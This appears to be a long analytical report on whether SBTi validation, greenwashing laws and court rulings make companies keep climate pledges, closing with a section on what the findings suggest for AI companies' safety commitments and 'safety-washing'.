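SBTi's partners are CDP, the World Resources Institute, the environmental group WWF, and two business networks (the United Nations Global Compact and the We Mean Business Coalition). Companies pay SBTi to validate their targets, and it also receives grants from foundations, including the Bezos Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation.

This arrangement creates two possible conflicts of interest. An organisation that earns fees from validation has a reason to write criteria that many companies can pass, and it may also favour its own methods. In 2021, Bill Baue, a sustainability consultant who had advised SBTi on technical questions, publicly complained that SBTi had conflicts of interest in choosing which target-setting methods to accept.

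SBTi's main response has been to reorganise as a charity registered in England, with validation moved into a separate company. A Technical Council now approves standards before the board of trustees adopts them. The separation is only partial, because the charity wholly owns the validation company. Fees alone do not prove that the checks are lax, since somebody has to pay for them, and approval from a validator known for approving anything would soon be worth little. But SBTi would lose income if its criteria were so strict that half of its companies left.

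The most serious dispute was over offsets. On 9 April 2024 SBTi's board announced that it would let companies use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, towards their scope 3 targets. Many staff members objected in a letter that the board had bypassed its procedures, and called for the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the trustees behind the decision to resign. Within days SBTi replied that it had not changed its standards, and that any change would go through research, public consultation and the Technical Council. Amaral announced his resignation in July, citing personal reasons.

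Supporters of the proposal argued that companies cannot clean up their suppliers quickly, and that credits would fund climate projects in the meantime. But suppose the furniture maker used 225,000 credits to claim a 25% cut in scope 3 emissions. If only 16% of those credits represented real reductions, as researchers estimated for a large sample of older projects, emissions would fall by 36,000 tonnes. Later in July 2024, SBTi published a review of the evidence it had collected, which suggested that various types of carbon credit did not deliver the promised reductions. SBTi's new standard still does not let companies meet their targets with offsets.

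The dispute can be read as a sign of weak governance, because the board tried to change a central rule before the experts had finished their work. It also shows that staff and procedures could stop the board. Either way, the reliability of an outside label depends on the organisation that issues it.

### Did companies invest more after validation?

SBTi's own 2021 progress report estimated that companies with approved targets cut their emissions by 12% in 2020, compared with an average of 10% across their economies, according to *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026). Validation may not explain the difference, because the pandemic affected some industries far more than others that year, and the companies had chosen to join.

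Studies of companies' plans also report fairly favourable results. Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim (2021) examined what changed when some companies with carbon targets adopted science-based ones. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the adopters' targets became more difficult, and they invested more in projects to reduce emissions, which were expected to save more carbon and money. Grewal has described the choice as a trade-off in which managers give up some influence over their targets in return for credibility.

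The study also found that companies that had already set and met ambitious targets were more likely to adopt science-based ones, so some of the extra investment might have happened anyway. Coqueret and colleagues point out that the savings were expected, not measured. A company may plan a heat pump that would save 5,000 tonnes a year and then open a new factory that emits 8,000, so its total emissions would rise.

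Also in 2021, Jannik Giesekam and colleagues compared companies' emissions with their science-based targets. Sun and colleagues report that many companies had reached their targets within the year of approval. The researchers asked whether the targets had "inspired rapid action or rewarded historical achievement". Pfizer's 20% target shows how the second could happen, since three of its eight years had passed before SBTi approved it.

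Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies also choose base years that make their targets easier to meet. Direct emissions tended to be higher in the base year than in the two years before and the two years after it, counting only years whose figures the company already knew when it made the commitment. This pattern covers commitments through both CDP and SBTi, so outside validation did not clearly prevent it.

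### Did emissions fall faster?

Bolton and Kacperczyk's 2021 draft included 455 companies that had made SBTi commitments or set SBTi targets by 2019. They found that companies' emissions fell significantly between the four years before a commitment and the four years after. But the effect was stronger for companies that reported targets to CDP, which does not require targets to fit a 1.5°C path, than for those in SBTi. If outside validation were the main cause of the cuts, the effect should have been stronger for the SBTi companies. It may have been weaker because those companies were already low emitters with fewer easy cuts left, or because the draft counted companies that had signed SBTi's commitment letter without setting a target. In the published version, from 2025, they still conclude that the commitments had little effect on the emissions of listed companies as a whole.

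Sun and colleagues used a stronger design. They matched 377 companies that had validated targets with 377 that did not, on revenue, number of employees, profit margin, environmental score and emissions, and compared how the two groups' scope 1 and 2 emissions changed between 2011 and 2021. In the simplest analysis, emissions at companies with validated targets fell about 10% relative to the others, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers controlled for changes in size, profitability and environmental score, the gap shrank to about 8.5% and narrowly missed significance.

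The yearly results show where the gap came from:

| Years since validation | Emissions relative to similar companies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3% | No |
| 1 | −3% | No |
| 2 | −9% | No |
| 3 | −13% | No |
| 4 | −25% | No |
| 5 | −52% | Yes |

A steadily growing effect would make sense if companies needed time to replace their equipment. But only six companies had been in the programme long enough to provide data for year five, so a single factory closure could change that year's figure a lot. With a stricter matching method, the overall effect was significant, at about 9%, but it again depended on a few early adopters. Year four was the only individual year with a significant result, and just nine companies had data for it.

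The first companies to join a voluntary scheme may be the most committed. Most companies in the sample adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, when validation had become common and customers or investors may have started to expect it. If these later adopters were less committed, they will not repeat the large falls in emissions seen among the first companies to join.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether validation worked better for companies that were already cleaner than others in their industry. It did for the cleanest 20% and 25%, but not for narrower groups such as the cleanest 10%. They found no effect for the dirtiest companies. None of the companies with validated targets in the matched sample came from the energy sector, so the study cannot show what validation does for oil companies.

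### An attempt to separate validation from selection

Matching can leave hidden differences between companies, so Coqueret and colleagues looked for something that pushed companies towards SBTi for reasons unrelated to their own plans. They used a climate reporting system for cities and regions, which CDP and ICLEI, a network of local governments, introduced at different times in different countries from 2018. They argue that the system made local climate action more visible and so put more pressure on local companies.

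Companies in countries with the system were 3.7 percentage points more likely to adopt a validated target, and their emissions per unit of revenue fell by an extra 0.047 percentage points a year on average. If that whole difference came from the extra companies that adopted targets, their emissions per unit of revenue fell by about an extra 1.3% a year (0.047 divided by 0.037). Over ten years, an effect of that size would leave the furniture maker's emissions per euro about 12% lower than they would otherwise have been.

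The study's estimate of the effect on total emissions was almost exactly zero, with a range from a cut of about 0.4% a year to a rise of the same size. A second method suggested a cut of 0.8%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The companies may have become more efficient while they grew, which is useful to an investor who compares companies by revenue but does less for the climate.

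The calculation also assumes that the reporting system affected companies' emissions only by leading them to adopt validated targets. But a city that starts measuring its emissions might also improve its bus service or press local factories to save energy. Because the researchers divide by 0.037, any such side effect on intensity would look 27 times larger in the final result. They tested for several problems of this kind and found little sign of them. For example, they found no link between the system's arrival and stricter environmental policy. These tests make the result more believable, but nobody can test the assumption directly.

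### Does outside assurance explain the effect?

Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, examined assurance, meaning outside checks of companies' reported emissions data. They studied listed companies' direct emissions from 2016 to 2021 and counted only the most demanding SBTi targets, which were net zero targets and cuts of more than 75%.

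The link between these targets and later emissions cuts was not significant once the researchers accounted for which companies paid for assurance. Companies with assurance cut their emissions by an extra 7.5% a year, whether or not they had a target. Before that adjustment, companies with these targets cut their emissions by about 5% more in the following year than other companies that reported emissions. Companies that had only signed the commitment letter showed no such difference.

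Companies with assurance also reported emissions about 14% higher than companies without it of similar size in the same industry and country. Companies without an outside check may choose favourable assumptions or leave out some emissions sources. An investor who compares reported figures could therefore rate the companies that measure most carefully lower.

This could be a selection effect, with the more serious companies choosing to pay for assurance. Auditing a company's fuel records does not itself reduce the fuel it burns, although better data may show managers where to save. The study's results suggest that some earlier research credited targets with cuts by companies that were already taking their emissions seriously.

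### Why the studies disagree

Dietz and Hastreiter reviewed recent difference-in-differences studies of SBTi and concluded that they show substantial selection and limited average short-term effects. This fits most of the evidence, but the studies measure different outcomes. Freiberg and colleagues looked at plans and investment, Berg and colleagues at direct emissions, and Sun and colleagues at combined scope 1 and 2 emissions. A company can invest more, become more efficient and still emit as much as before.

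How companies account for electricity probably matters too. An analysis of 3,113 listed companies between 2015 and 2024 found improvements in scope 1 and market-based scope 2 after companies joined SBTi, but none in location-based scope 2 or scope 3. Certificates could therefore explain the gains in purchased electricity, but not those in scope 1.

*Behind Schedule*, a study of corporate commitments that included SBTi and CDP targets, instead measured progress towards targets. It found that 72% of companies were behind the path they had committed to.

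Validation could also have effects that none of these comparisons measure. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies were more likely to commit when a larger share of their industry had done so the year before. If companies with targets also push competitors without them to cut emissions, comparing the two groups will make validation look less effective than it is. But companies in the same industry face the same customers and energy prices, so they might have committed at similar times without influencing each other.

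Banks may also spread the effect. *Decarbonization Commitments*, a set of lecture slides by Kacperczyk (2025), describes research on 22 banks that made SBTi commitments. Berg and colleagues summarise the related finding that companies with larger carbon footprints received less credit if they borrowed from committed banks. Reduced credit gives high emitters a reason to change, but it may also leave them with less money for cleaner equipment.

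Validated targets are probably associated with somewhat better efficiency, and perhaps with larger emissions cuts after several years, but validation is unlikely to have a large average effect on total emissions in the first few years. Any effect should be weaker across the whole economy, because the biggest emitters are the least likely to join validation programs.

### What Version 2.0 changes

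SBTi has rewritten its rules for companies, and many of the changes address what happens after validation. Its *Main Changes Document Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) gives four reasons for the revision: to follow the latest science, handle scope 3 emissions better, assess whether companies achieve their targets, and fit better with other standards. SBTi published the standard in June 2026 after two years of work and two public consultations. It takes effect on 31 January 2027, but companies can submit targets under the old criteria for another year.

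| | Old rules | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | One combined target allowed | Separate targets, each covering all emissions in the scope |
| Scope 2 emissions targets | Could use market-based figures | Location-based figures only |
| Long-term net zero target | Required by the net zero standard | Optional |
| Transition plan | Not required | Required, with approval from the company's highest governing body |
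| Outside assurance of emissions data | Not required | Required for larger companies |
| Check at the end of the target | None | Assessment at the end of each five-year cycle |

Under a combined target, the furniture maker could make the whole cut from 100,000 tonnes to 58,000 by buying renewable electricity certificates for 42,000 tonnes of its electricity emissions, without changing its boilers or trucks. If it had a separate 42% target for each scope, it would have to cut scope 1 from 40,000 tonnes to 23,200, and the certificates wouldn't count toward that cut.

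For scope 2, the company can either cut its location-based emissions or raise the share of low-carbon electricity that it uses or matches with certificates. For the second option, SBTi sets conditions on where the power comes from and generally requires the power plants to be no more than 15 years old, which would exclude many of the old hydropower certificates that have been common in Europe. A large company whose electricity use is growing by more than 20% a year cannot choose the second option and must set an emissions target.

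The scope 3 rules are stricter in some ways and looser in others. A company must now cover every category that makes up at least 5% of its scope 3 emissions, excluding investments. For the furniture maker the threshold is 45,000 tonnes, so it could no longer ignore the 100,000 tonnes from discarded furniture, as it could when a target had to cover only two thirds of scope 3 emissions. But companies can leave out parts of some categories that they have no practical influence over, if they report and justify the exclusion. In some cases they can also ask SBTi to exempt the use of their products, which is the largest source of emissions for many manufacturers.

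A company can promise to increase the share of its spending that goes to suppliers with good climate plans, instead of promising to cut scope 3 emissions. The furniture maker can choose its sawmills more easily than it can measure their emissions, so this target may be more practical. But the share could rise while the sawmills' emissions stayed the same.

### Checking whether companies delivered

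The end-of-cycle assessment is the most important addition. At the end of each five-year target, a company has to publish a full emissions inventory, report its progress and explain what held it back. This would make it harder for a company to let a target lapse without reporting the result. Larger companies, which SBTi calls Category A and defines by size, location and emissions, must also have outsiders check the assessment.

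SBTi requires only limited assurance for large companies' emissions inventories. Berg and colleagues explain that this relies more on managers' own statements, and less on examining documents, than the stronger "reasonable assurance". Making assurance compulsory could also weaken it as a sign of commitment, because the companies that now pay for it voluntarily may be the ones that already intended to cut their emissions. Requiring it of every large company should make the figures more reliable, but may not bring the emissions cuts of 7.5% a year associated with voluntary assurance.

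SBTi's summary of the changes also mentions no penalty for missing a target. A company can describe the barriers it faced, which may be useful to others, as FedEx's explanation about aviation fuel was. But if it can miss a target, explain why and have the next one validated on the same terms, the assessment's effect will depend on whether investors, customers and journalists act on the result, and they have rarely punished companies for missing emissions targets.

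Companies can also leave when their first target ends. Hans and Mooldijk (2026) note in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, an analysis for NewClimate Institute, that the standard requires companies to set a near-term target but not to replace it when it ends. A target validated in 2027 would end around 2032, so we won't know for several years how many companies stay for a second cycle.

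### Can the label still separate strong targets from weak ones?

Hans and Mooldijk welcome much of Version 2.0, including the transition plans and the move from validating promises to verifying progress. They mainly criticize its flexibility. Two carmakers could both have validated targets even if one promised to cut the emissions from its cars and the other was exempt from doing so. An investor who knew only that both targets were validated could not tell which company had promised more.

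Under its old rules, SBTi validated targets from both Shein, an ultra-fast-fashion company, and H&M Group as consistent with 1.5°C. H&M has promised to buy only renewable electricity throughout its supply chain by 2030, and has published detailed data on its suppliers' energy use. Shein has promised 100% renewable energy only for its own operations, although its value chain produces 95% of its emissions. Hans and Mooldijk write that Shein's 2030 target would allow its emissions to more than double from their 2021 level. So the label was already a poor guide in some cases before SBTi added more options.

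SBTi argues that some companies need the flexibility. A steelmaker may replace a furnace only once in 20 years, so its emissions cannot fall by the same amount every year. The new rules let companies in such industries set a target for replacing their equipment instead, but those that do must also set a long-term target. SBTi also removed some easy options. Companies can no longer set scope 3 targets based on a 7% yearly fall in emissions intensity, because SBTi found no scientific pathway to support the method. They can no longer set intensity targets for scope 2 either.

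There is also a case for making net zero targets optional in the Corporate Net-Zero Standard. The removals in 2024 showed that many companies had promised such targets before they knew how to set them, and early evidence suggests that net zero targets do little to emissions in the first few years. Checking a company's results after five years may be more useful than accepting an unchecked promise for 2050. The drawback is that a company can now hold a validation under the net zero standard without having said when, or whether, it will reach net zero.

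Hans and Mooldijk also found little evidence that targets for choosing better suppliers reduce emissions. They regret that SBTi dropped a draft rule that would have phased in hourly matching of clean electricity for large users. Companies can instead earn optional recognition, starting at 50% hourly matching and rising to 90% from 2035. SBTi has asked for more evidence on the subject, so a later version may go further.

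They worry that SBTi may end up mobilising many companies rather than identifying leaders. A looser standard could bring in more large emitters, but the companies that most need encouragement to join often have the weakest targets, so a single label cannot both attract them and identify leaders well.

Hans and Mooldijk suggest stricter standards for each industry, or an additional "Gold" validation for the best targets. The industry standards might help more, because companies in the same industry would have to set comparable targets. SBTi is already developing new standards for cars and electricity, and plans to start work on oil and gas in 2027. Until 31 January 2028, companies will be able to choose between the old rules and the new ones, so readers will need to check which version SBTi used to validate a target.

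## Do stricter rules make companies keep their pledges or drop them?

SBTi can remove a company from its list, but it cannot fine or sue it. Governments and courts have stronger powers, and people disagree about how companies respond to them. Supporters of strict rules expect companies to keep their promises if they have to publish their results or could face penalties for empty claims. Critics expect companies to go quiet about their climate plans (greenhushing) or drop their targets to avoid being sued over them. The 2020 targets give the critics some support, because more of these targets disappeared in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure.

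Whether a company does better to keep a pledge or drop it may depend on how clear the rules are. Suppose the furniture maker, with revenue of €500 million, earns an extra €200,000 a year by advertising that it aims to be carbon neutral. A new law then allows fines of 3% of revenue, or €15 million, for claims without enough evidence. If the chance of a fine is 5% a year, the expected cost is €750,000, so the company would do better to delete the claim. It could instead spend €100,000 a year on gathering evidence. If that lowers the chance of a fine to 0.5%, the total cost is €175,000, which is less than the claim earns. But if the law is so unclear that good evidence only lowers the chance to 2%, the total is €400,000, and the company would again do better to delete the claim. In all three cases it could keep burning as much gas in its boilers as before, because the law only covers what the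 company says.

### Canada's greenwashing law

Canada's law was close to the unclear version. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Competition Act to cover claims about the environmental benefits of a business. Companies had to support these claims with "adequate and proper substantiation" that followed an internationally recognised methodology, but the law did not list the accepted methodologies. The maximum penalty for a first offence was C$10 million or three times the benefit from the claim, whichever was higher. If nobody could work out the benefit, it was 3% of worldwide revenue.

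The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers that had promised net zero emissions from their operations by 2050, removed nearly everything from its website and social media accounts as the law took effect. It blamed uncertainty about what companies could now say, but did not withdraw the promise. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, and CPP Investments, which invests the national pension plan's money, dropped its commitment to reach net zero by 2050. Both mentioned the change in the law, though the bank also had doubts about how it had measured its progress.

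These reactions came before anybody had tested the law. Private parties gained the right to bring greenwashing cases to the Competition Tribunal in June 2025, but Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), a law firm with business clients, reported months later that none had done so. By then the government was already planning to cut the law back, which it said would "support investment certainty", according to Riley, a competition lawyer. Kuzma and Rudge, of the law firm Osler, explain that the amendments, which took effect on 26 March 2026, removed the methodology requirement and stopped private parties from bringing cases under that provision. Companies still need adequate evidence, and private parties can still challenge claims under the broader ban on misleading statements (Gowling WLG, *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing*).

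Canada provides the clearest evidence that liability can lead companies to delete their claims, because companies there acted quickly and named the law as their reason. It is less clear whether the public lost anything useful. Some of the deleted claims may have been true but hard to prove, and others may have been advertising that the law was meant to stop. Oil sands production reached a record in 2024, and probably would have even if the web pages had stayed up.

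### What did courts do with vague and precise pledges?

European judges have mostly used older consumer law, which bans misleading advertising of any kind. In 2022 the Dutch campaign group Fossielvrij sued the airline KLM over 19 advertisements, and the Amsterdam District Court (2024) found 15 of them misleading. One, a poster at Schiphol airport, showed a child on a swing and invited travellers to join KLM in creating a more sustainable future. The judges objected that the poster did not name any environmental benefit or explain which part of flying it applied to. It also presented an ambition as though it were already happening. KLM's website gave more information, but the judges did not think this made up for the vague advertising.

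Some of KLM's more specific claims also failed. The airline called its first passenger flight on synthetic kerosene an important milestone, but the flight was an experiment it had not repeated and did not plan to repeat. Its "CO2ZERO" option, which let customers pay for tree planting or cleaner fuel, wrongly suggested that they could cancel out their flight's emissions.

The judges accepted a table showing the KLM Group's emissions from 2005 to 2020 and its ambition for 2030, because the figures supported KLM's statement that emissions had fallen. KLM also had a target, validated by SBTi, to emit 12% less in 2030 than in 2019 and 30% less per passenger-kilometre. But the validation did not help KLM in court, because the advertisements made no specific claims based on it.

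KLM told the court that it had dropped the advertisements to be safe, although it still thought they were lawful. The judges therefore saw no need to ban them. They also refused to ban "similar" advertisements, because a ban with unclear limits could make KLM say less than the law allowed. The case brought KLM bad publicity and about €18,000 in legal costs.

TotalEnergies' pledge was misleading even though it had a date. When the French oil company changed its name in 2021, it told customers on its website that it was "aiming for carbon neutrality by 2050 together with society". In court it argued that this was only an ambition, and that no definition of carbon neutrality bound private companies. The Paris Judicial Court (2025) decided that "ambition" and "commitment" meant the same to consumers. The court based its definition of carbon neutrality on the Paris Agreement and the IPCC's reports,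 because the company had referred to the agreement's goals.

The judges objected that TotalEnergies had not told customers it was following its own scenario, which went against scientific recommendations to stop investing in new oil and gas. They did not decide whether the company could reach carbon neutrality while making such investments. A second web page was misleading for the same reason. It gave many more details, including a target of 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030 and the names of wind, biogas and hydrogen projects, but left out the company's plans for oil.

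The court found only three of 44 communications misleading, according to *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) by Jones Day, the law firm that defended the company. The judges decided that similar statements on the corporate website and in the press were company news, not directly connected to selling a product. According to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025), TotalEnergies had to pay €39,000, made up of €8,000 to each of three campaign groups and €15,000 in legal costs, and publish the judgment on its website for 180 days. Another company could avoid this kind of case by moving its pledge from its shop pages to its investor pages.

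Investors can bring their own cases, as the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder group, did against the gas producer Santos. Santos had promised to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and to net zero by 2040. The group argued that the plan relied on undisclosed and unreasonable assumptions, including about how much carbon Santos could capture and store. Australia's Federal Court dismissed the case in February 2026. White & Case's *Australian Federal Court dismisses Santos greenwashing case* reports that the judge accepted that long-range targets have to rest on assumptions about the future, and found that Santos had reasonable grounds for its own. Santos had also distinguished between what would happen, what was conditional and what was uncertain. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*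 quotes the judge describing the 2040 target as a prediction of what Santos could do "if markets, technologies and regulatory regimes emerge as anticipated".

Santos may also have benefited from addressing investors. The judge assumed that they would read at least one of the company's reports and take "clean" gas to mean cleaner than coal or diesel. Travellers passing an airport poster cannot be expected to look for that much context.

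In 2021 a Dutch district court ordered Shell to cut emissions in all three scopes by a net 45% between 2019 and 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order. It agreed that Shell had a legal duty to help limit climate change, but found no scientific consensus on how much one oil company had to cut. Even after Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, put the experts' figures on the same basis, the estimated cuts for oil ranged from 28.5% to 51.7%. The judges also noted that if Shell sold gas to a customer that had been burning coal, Shell's scope 3 emissions would rise while the world's emissions might fall.

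Shell's own target helped it on scopes 1 and 2. The company had promised a 50% cut between 2016 and 2030, which both sides agreed was more than Milieudefensie was asking for, and had achieved 31% by the end of 2023. The judges therefore saw no threat of a breach, even though Shell had weakened targets before. Shell also argued that it had no influence over its customers' emissions, but the judges rejected this partly because it had set scope 3 targets itself. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should publish targets for its own operations but not for its customers' emissions, which usually make up most of an oil company's total.

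| Company | What it said or promised | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLM | Travellers could join it in creating a more sustainable future | Misleading | No specific benefit |
| KLM | A table of past emissions with a 2030 ambition | Allowed | The figures supported the text |
| TotalEnergies | Carbon neutrality by 2050 "together with society" | Misleading on three consumer web pages | It did not disclose its own scenario |
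| Santos | A 26–30% cut by 2030 and net zero by 2040, in scopes 1 and 2 | Not misleading | Reasonable grounds and stated conditions |
| Shell | A 50% cut in scopes 1 and 2 by 2030 | No order to cut | The target exceeded the claimants' demand, and Shell had made progress |

Specific, well-documented pledges did better than vague ones in these cases, but the judges applied different laws, and none of them penalised a company for missing a climate target. The rulings give companies a reason to explain their pledges or stop advertising them, but much less reason to meet them.

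The Shell case could still change this. Milieudefensie has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that a duty without a number is too weak (Insurance Journal, 2026). It expects a ruling in the first half of 2027, according to its article *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026). The group filed a second case in April 2026 to stop Shell from drilling new oil and gas fields. In May 2026, however, Germany's highest civil court rejected climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. The court did not accept that it had a role in imposing such duties, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

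### Why did the banking alliance close?

Banks faced legal risk for making climate pledges together. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with UN backing, asked its members to set targets for the emissions they finance. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Reuters, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Six major American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, left around the end of 2024, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed.

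In April 2025 the alliance began letting members aim to keep warming well below 2°C instead of to 1.5°C, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In late August the alliance's leaders asked the remaining members to vote on replacing it with published guidance. UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance, said the leaders wanted to find the best way to keep supporting banks. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for investment firms, had suspended its work in January, soon after BlackRock left, according to the news site ESG Dive (2025).

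Most of the departing banks did not publicly blame the antitrust allegations. They generally said they would continue their climate work independently, and Barclays said the alliance no longer had enough global banks to support its plans. Each departure made membership less useful to the remaining banks and made them more conspicuous to hostile politicians. The alliance's looser rules did not stop the departures, which suggests strict climate standards were not the main reason for them.

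Banks that left the alliance could keep their own targets, though Wells Fargo abandoned its net zero goal for financed emissions in February 2025. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) describes research at the London School of Economics that found "little progress or weakened action" among banks, 61% of which had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. The research came out less than three weeks after the alliance closed, so it mostly reflects decisions banks made while the alliance existed. It also assessed banks' policies rather than their emissions.

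### Why did BP and Shell retreat?

BP's production target was one of the most precise pledges in the oil industry, but the company still dropped it. In 2020 BP promised to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, a fall from about 2.6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. In 2023 it reduced the promised cut to 25%, which would leave production at about 2 million barrels a day. In February 2025 it abandoned the target and planned to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, close to its 2024 level. Its chief executive said that BP had gone "too far, too fast" in moving away from oil.

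Shell weakened its targets while the 2021 court order was still in force. In March 2024 it changed its 2030 target from a 20% cut in emissions per unit of energy sold to a cut of 15–20%, and it dropped its target of a 45% cut by 2035. According to the Hague judges, Shell also planned to keep oil production steady until 2030 and increase its sales of liquefied natural gas by 20–30%. It expected to invest about $100 billion in oil and gas production between 2023 and 2030, more than half of it in fields not yet producing.

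Both companies had enough reason to retreat without a new greenwashing law. Oil and gas had become more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and shareholders were pressing both for higher returns. Fear of lawsuits may have affected how they worded their new plans, but profits better explain the changes in production.

### What do the EU rules now require?

The EU has tightened its rules on advertising while loosening those on reporting. Since September 2026, a consumer protection directive has banned vague environmental claims that companies cannot demonstrate, according to CMS's *The EU Green Claims Directive*. For promises about the future, the directive sets a test that the Paris judges quoted. A company needs public, verifiable commitments and a realistic plan with measurable deadlines, and an independent expert must check the plan regularly. If the furniture maker printed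 "we aim to be carbon neutral" in its catalogue, it would have to publish a plan and the expert's findings. The rule applies only to commercial communications, so it might not cover the same sentence in a report to investors.

A separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would require companies to get their evidence checked before making a claim. In June 2025 the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. It objected that the draft would heavily burden about 30 million very small companies, Just Drinks reported. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, negotiators cancelled their next meeting, but the Commission's 2026 work programme still listed the proposal as pending.

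The EU's simplification package, agreed in December 2025, made larger changes to reporting. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive would have covered about 50,000 companies, but most are now excluded because it applies only to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue. The furniture maker would still have to report if it had enough employees.

The package also removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan from a second directive, on companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains. The Hague judges had cited both directives as reasons Shell would have to prepare such a plan. Companies that still report must describe their transition plan if they have one, but the EU no longer generally requires one.

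A medium-sized company in the EU therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises a climate pledge, but usually breaks no rule if it publishes nothing. These rules encourage silence more than the earlier plans would have, because wider reporting duties would have forced many companies to publish their emissions even if they made no pledge.

### Silence, withdrawal and emissions

Some companies set climate targets but keep quiet about them, which is called greenhushing. Researchers can measure it only by asking companies what they don't publish. In 2022, South Pole, which sells carbon credits, surveyed about 1,200 companies and found that about a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. Withdrawal is easier to count, because researchers can compare documents from different years. In PwC's 2026 analysis, 18% of companies had lowered their climate ambitions.

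These figures suggest that silence may be about as common as open retreat, but they come from different companies and years. The two categories also overlap, since a company that stops talking about its target may have dropped it. Stricter disclosure rules are not the only cause of silence. Sustainability reporting by S&P 500 companies fell after American regulators stopped defending a federal climate disclosure rule in court, while many politicians were attacking climate commitments.

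Neither measure shows whether emissions changed. The best evidence comes from laws that require companies to publish their emissions, whether or not they have made a pledge. Britain began requiring this of its listed companies in 2013. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) found that these companies' emissions fell by about 8% more than those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Tomar (2023) found a fall of about 8% at American factories and power plants after the government began publishing their emissions. Tomar attributes this to managers being able to compare their plants with competitors'.

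Both studies used data on direct emissions, so energy certificates could not have produced the results. Reporting was also mandatory, which reduces the selection effect. But both laws were new to the companies they covered, and the cuts may have been easy ones that managers had overlooked. If the furniture maker cut its scope 1 emissions by 8%, it would save 3,200 tonnes out of its total of a million.

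No comparable study has shown that greenwashing laws reduce emissions, and most of these laws are too recent to judge. They may also have less effect than emissions reporting rules, because a company can comply with a greenwashing law by deleting a web page, whereas reporting rules require it to publish its emissions even if it has no target.

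## What lessons have researchers drawn for AI safety commitments?

Few writers have drawn lessons for AI safety commitments from greenwashing or climate disclosure. They rely mostly on argument, and none has measured whether AI companies' promises fail in the same ways as climate pledges. Other researchers have studied what AI companies promised and did, and reached similar conclusions with hardly any reference to climate. Their findings are stronger evidence because they come from AI companies' own conduct, while a resemblance between industries only gives a reason to expect similar behaviour.

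Together, these writers suggest that AI companies should define their terms, set a fixed measure of progress, let outsiders check both their promises and their results, and report the commitments they miss. The history of climate pledges also suggests that someone should keep a list of withdrawn promises.

### Machinewashing and safety-washing

The word "machinewashing" dates from 2018 and means misleading people about how ethical a company's AI is. Business ethicists have compared it with greenwashing point by point. They argue that companies use similar methods for both, and for similar reasons: the rules are unclear, campaigners and customers are pressing for change, and competitors are making similar claims.

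| Method | Greenwashing | Machinewashing |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words | "Eco-friendly" products | Principles for "trustworthy" AI |
| Images and labels | A green label that the product has not earned | An AI certificate without adequate checks behind it |
| Omission | Presenting a legal duty as a voluntary achievement | Using property rights to keep outsiders from assessing an algorithm |
| Symbolic action | Efficient light bulbs from a factory that pollutes rivers | An ethics board that achieves nothing |
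| Lobbying | Opposing environmental laws behind a green image | Promoting ethics guidelines to delay regulation |

The ethicists also describe where the comparison fails. People can see an oil spill, but they may never notice that an algorithm is biased against them. A company can change its software with an update. Regulators can test a product's ingredients or inspect a factory, but they can rarely assess an algorithm unless its owner cooperates. The ethicists also thought that AI lacked the kind of watchdogs that check environmental claims. That was true in the early 2020s, but several groups now grade AI companies. The comparison is a good checklist for spotting misleading claims, but it contains no data on how common they are.

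"AI washing" usually means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or how well it works. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) pairs types of AI washing with types of greenwashing, and traces both to technical claims that outsiders can't easily verify. A company that oversells its AI isn't necessarily breaking a safety promise, so this research is less relevant to safety commitments.

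People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI use the narrower term "safety-washing" for misleading people into thinking that an AI product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. For example, a company might set up a safety team and feature it in interviews but give it little power. Critics expect safety-washing to make the word "safety" lose its meaning, draw people into jobs at companies they would otherwise avoid, and leave everyone less prepared for accidents. Companies that can get credit for safety with little effort also have less reason to do the expensive work. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code is consistent with this, because its members improved more slowly than other companies while sharing a badge.

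One objection to the climate comparison is that anyone can look up a company's emissions, but experts disagree about what makes AI safe. A researcher who thinks discrimination is the main danger isn't deceiving anyone by calling work on it "safety". Accusations of safety-washing could be used to attack people with different priorities. Companies could avoid some of this confusion by using narrower terms, such as "preventing loss of control" or "reducing bias".

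Outside certification is another possible remedy, but it may not stay rigorous. When large companies got involved in Fair Trade, standards seem to have weakened and poor labels multiplied. Coffee and AI have little in common, so this is weak evidence. SBTi's history is a closer parallel, and it gives reasons for both concern and reassurance. Its board tried to loosen the rules on offsets, but its staff and procedures stopped the change.

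### Define the terms

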